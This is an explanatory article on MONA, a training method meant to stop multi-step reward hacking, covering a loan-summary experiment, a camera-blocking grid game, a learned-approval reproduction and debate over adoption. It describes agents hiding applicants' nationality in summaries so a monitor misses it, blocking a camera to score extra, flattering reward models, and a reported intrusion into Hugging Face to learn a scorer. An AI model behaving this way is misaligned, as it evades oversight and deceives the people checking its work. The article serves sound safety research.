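In the second experiment, the agent summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that used only cash flow could average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

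MONA agents reached roughly that score. Ordinary agents scored higher while hardly ever triggering the monitor, which suggests that their summaries conveyed nationality in a form the monitor missed. To check, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary agents' performance fell sharply, while the MONA agents' stayed the same. Each method had five training runs.

The monitor itself made little difference. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid it. They suspect that earlier training had made the model less likely to mention nationality, so it found a hidden method more easily than an open one. A model can therefore end up concealing forbidden reasoning even without being penalised for it.

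Farquhar and colleagues also tested approval that depended on outcomes. They gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model, which made the loan decision, and used the resulting reward as the approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to convey nationality to the fixed copy, even though its training was myopic. Myopic training removed its incentive to cooperate with its own future self, but it could still earn approval by influencing the copy's decision.

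The same kind of fixed decision-maker helped show whether the original hack needed two steps. Early in ordinary training, it could use the agent's summaries fairly well, so the hack needed little coordination. Later, the agent used its own summaries better than the fixed decision-maker did, which suggests that the agent had learned to coordinate its two steps.

### Blocking a camera

The third experiment used a game on a 4-by-4 grid, in which an agent is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. The agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 per move, so it can gain by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. If the honest solution took 10 moves and the cheat took 25, the honest solution would earn 0.90 points and the cheat 1.75. The designers' scoring subtracts a point for the second box instead of adding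 one, so the cheat would be worth −0.25 to them.

The researchers set the approval by calculating how well a policy that solved the game honestly would do from each position. An agent that looked only one step ahead, as in MONA, didn't learn to block the camera. Agents that planned further ahead cheated more often.

The researchers then added random noise to the approval. Noisier approval made the one-step agent less reliable, and agents had to look further ahead to perform well. Even with a lot of noise, agents that looked ahead the right number of steps performed well without cheating, so approval can be useful without being perfect. With no approval at all, the agent had to look further ahead to solve the game, but it avoided cheating better than with very noisy approval, so a poor overseer can be worse than none.

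In another test, the researchers started with an agent that always cheated, and it stopped cheating when trained with MONA. This matters because an agent that didn't already cheat might avoid cheating only because it never discovers how. When the researchers increased the number of boxes needed to block the camera, agents could plan further ahead without cheating, but designers of a real system won't know how many steps the easiest hack takes.

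These three environments illustrate how MONA works, but they are a weaker guide to how much it would help elsewhere, because the researchers designed them to make cheating attractive and easy to observe. The researchers also built an auction game in which they expected ordinary training to teach two agents to collude. The agents explored several ways of colluding but settled on none, so the game couldn't test whether MONA would prevent collusion.

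### A small reproduction with learned approval

An overseer can't rate every step of a long training run, so developers will probably need a learned model of approval. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried this in the camera game. For each move, one small classifier estimated the chance of honest behaviour and another estimated the chance of cheating. The difference between these estimates was the reward.

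| Training | Cheated | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with approval calculated from an honest policy | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the original team released, so they confirm what those data show but don't independently replicate the neural-network training. Heath reran a simpler version of the experiment, which calculates the best policy directly.

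The result for learned approval is hard to interpret because an agent that fails most of the time has little chance to cheat. The agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Heath acknowledges that longer training might have taught it to do the task or to cheat.

This preprint deserves little weight as a test of MONA. It has one author, covers one toy game and mostly reports single training runs, whereas Farquhar and colleagues published their paper at ICML 2025, a peer-reviewed conference. Heath also describes the game's aim as putting a ball in a box, which differs from the original paper's description. The work is more useful as software for further experiments. It also points to the difficulty of making learned approval guide the agent towards success as well as away from cheating.

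### Choosing the length of a step

Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step as large as the overseer can evaluate accurately, but safely below the size at which the agent could do unacceptable harm. These limits can conflict if a single action can cause a disaster that the overseer wouldn't foresee.

Very short steps aren't necessarily better. In a discussion of the blog post, Shah considered an agent that books restaurants by clicking on web pages. If each step were about the size of a single click, he would instead use steps of perhaps 100 such actions.

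Developers can also let the agent optimise rewards over a few steps and use approval to account for everything after that. This usually improves performance and allows more hacking, but a shorter horizon doesn't always lower the return. Farquhar and colleagues construct a task where an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

Harm can also build up over many short steps. In the earlier example where 20 heavy sales in a row crash the market, each sale is more profitable than the alternatives, so even a myopic agent might make all 20. MONA removes the reward for preparing a later gain, but here each sale is profitable immediately, so the overseer has to look at the earlier sales and lower the approval for the next one before the total becomes dangerous.

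### Who approves and what they may see

The overseer can form an approval in several ways, which Farquhar and colleagues rank roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer forms the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predict how they would finish the task themselves | Excludes plans they couldn't carry out |
| Predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Excludes plans whose value they can't see |
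| Ask a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | It may foresee a successful hack and forecast a high reward without explaining why |
| Finish the task themselves and use the result | The agent may steer them into completing a hack |
| Have the AI finish the task in a simulator | Rewards hacks that work in the simulator |
| Have the AI finish the task in reality | Same incentives as ordinary training |

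They expect that predicting an action's usefulness will often be the best compromise. The blog post allows prediction markets as a source of approval, but the paper's greater caution is justified, because a trader in such a market profits by forecasting the reward correctly, whether or not the agent earns it honestly.

The overseer may see the agent's earlier actions, and Shah would also show them the immediate result of the current one. Showing this result shouldn't create a new problem in principle, because the agent already has an incentive to control it. In the restaurant example, the overseer could see which page a click opened and avoid approving an obvious mistake. If they approved a wrong click, they could approve going back at the next step, so the agent would be inefficient but not useless.

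The agent may explain why an action is useful, which lets the overseer approve ideas they wouldn't have thought of. But a persuasive explanation can also get a bad action approved. One commenter proposed having AI debaters criticise each step. The commenter also suggested telling human raters to prefer several steps they understand to one leap they can't follow, even if the leap is correct.

### Hacks that fit in one step

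An overseer who rates flattery or invented evidence highly will still teach the agent to produce it. For example, in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), models trained on single turns and models trained on whole conversations both kept scoring higher with the reward model, while their performance on a separate benchmark, MindEval, eventually fell. Both used some of the same tricks, such as asking several questions at once. Myopic training would not have removed a trick that already raises the score within one turn.

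The same paper reports that models trained only on the next turn tend to favour that turn even when this makes the whole conversation worse. Non-myopic approval should reduce this problem, but only if the raters consider what each reply will lead to.

Richard Ngo, a critic of myopic training, raised a deeper objection in 2020, which Filan put to Lindner. An overseer rates an action by imagining its consequences, and the agent can exploit mistakes in that forecast. Suppose an AI is writing a book, and an overseer approves the first paragraph because they picture a bestseller, without realising that the book would be propaganda for AI. Training on this approval could reward the start of a harmful long-term plan, even though the agent never receives a later reward. MONA prevents the agent from learning hacks through their real outcomes, but it can't correct an overseer's forecast that is wrong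 in the agent's favour.

### Good strategies the overseer can't understand

MONA also discourages good plans that look bad. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who recognised only afterwards that it was brilliant. An overseer asked to forecast its value would have rated it badly, so Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA.

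In Go, training on a human's forecast would weaken play for no benefit, because the rules define winning exactly. In the trading firm, a baffling plan with a high reported profit might be brilliant, or it might exploit a mistake in how the firm measures profit. Training on outcomes would reinforce both kinds of plan. MONA gives up the brilliant plans to avoid reinforcing the exploits, which makes sense only if the exploits would do enough damage to outweigh the loss.

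A MONA agent can still outperform people, because they can often recognise a good idea they wouldn't have had. It might also carry out plans that people understand faster or on a larger scale than any person could. One reader asked whether developers could get the same benefit by letting an AI overseer choose the actions. Shah and colleagues replied that both language-model agents improved on their initial performance according to the true reward. This is better evidence for the loan task than for the coding task, where the overseer was stronger at the start because only the agent had instructions to program badly.

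### Whether developers should use it yet

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because they considered those agents too weak and their uses too low-stakes to justify the loss of performance. They advised developers to improve their monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even rare disguised failures would be intolerable and developers don't trust their monitor to catch them all.

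Some of that reasoning is now out of date. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently to learn how a scorer worked, so agents are no longer reliably weak or limited to low-stakes settings. Such an attack takes many steps before any reward arrives, and MONA is meant to avoid encouraging that kind of behaviour. But the incident doesn't show that rewards for long sequences caused the attack, or that MONA would have prevented it. People also detected the attack, while the case for MONA is strongest for hacks they can't detect. The incident makes it more urgent to test MONA on realistic agents, but it isn't enough to justify using the method everywhere.

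Developers already do something similar when they train chat models on people's ratings of single replies. For agents that take many steps, *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes training on the reward for the whole sequence as standard. In one of its coding experiments, that reward rose by 0.331 during training while the average score for individual steps fell by 0.097. The agent might have learned to give up quality to raise a flawed final score, but a step that scores badly can also be a useful part of a good solution. A MONA agent would avoid such steps in either case, unless the overseer understood their purpose.

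A reader of the blog post asked why companies hadn't adopted MONA if it worked. Shah declined to speculate about their reasons, but noted that MONA often lowers the measured reward and that serious reward hacking was still uncommon at the time. Some critics argue that developers willing to lose that much performance should use other safeguards instead, such as weaker models where possible, unless the loss is tiny or there is good evidence of hidden long-term hacking.

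Defenders reply that developers could measure the benefit even if nobody notices the hacking. A coding agent might learn to leave out error checks to make its programs faster, and developers might blame the resulting failures on bad luck. If they trained another agent with MONA and its code caused fewer failures, they would have a reason to switch without knowing what the first agent had done wrong. Defenders also expect a company's first attempt at MONA to go badly, because giving useful approval takes practice, so they want researchers to start practising before the method is needed.
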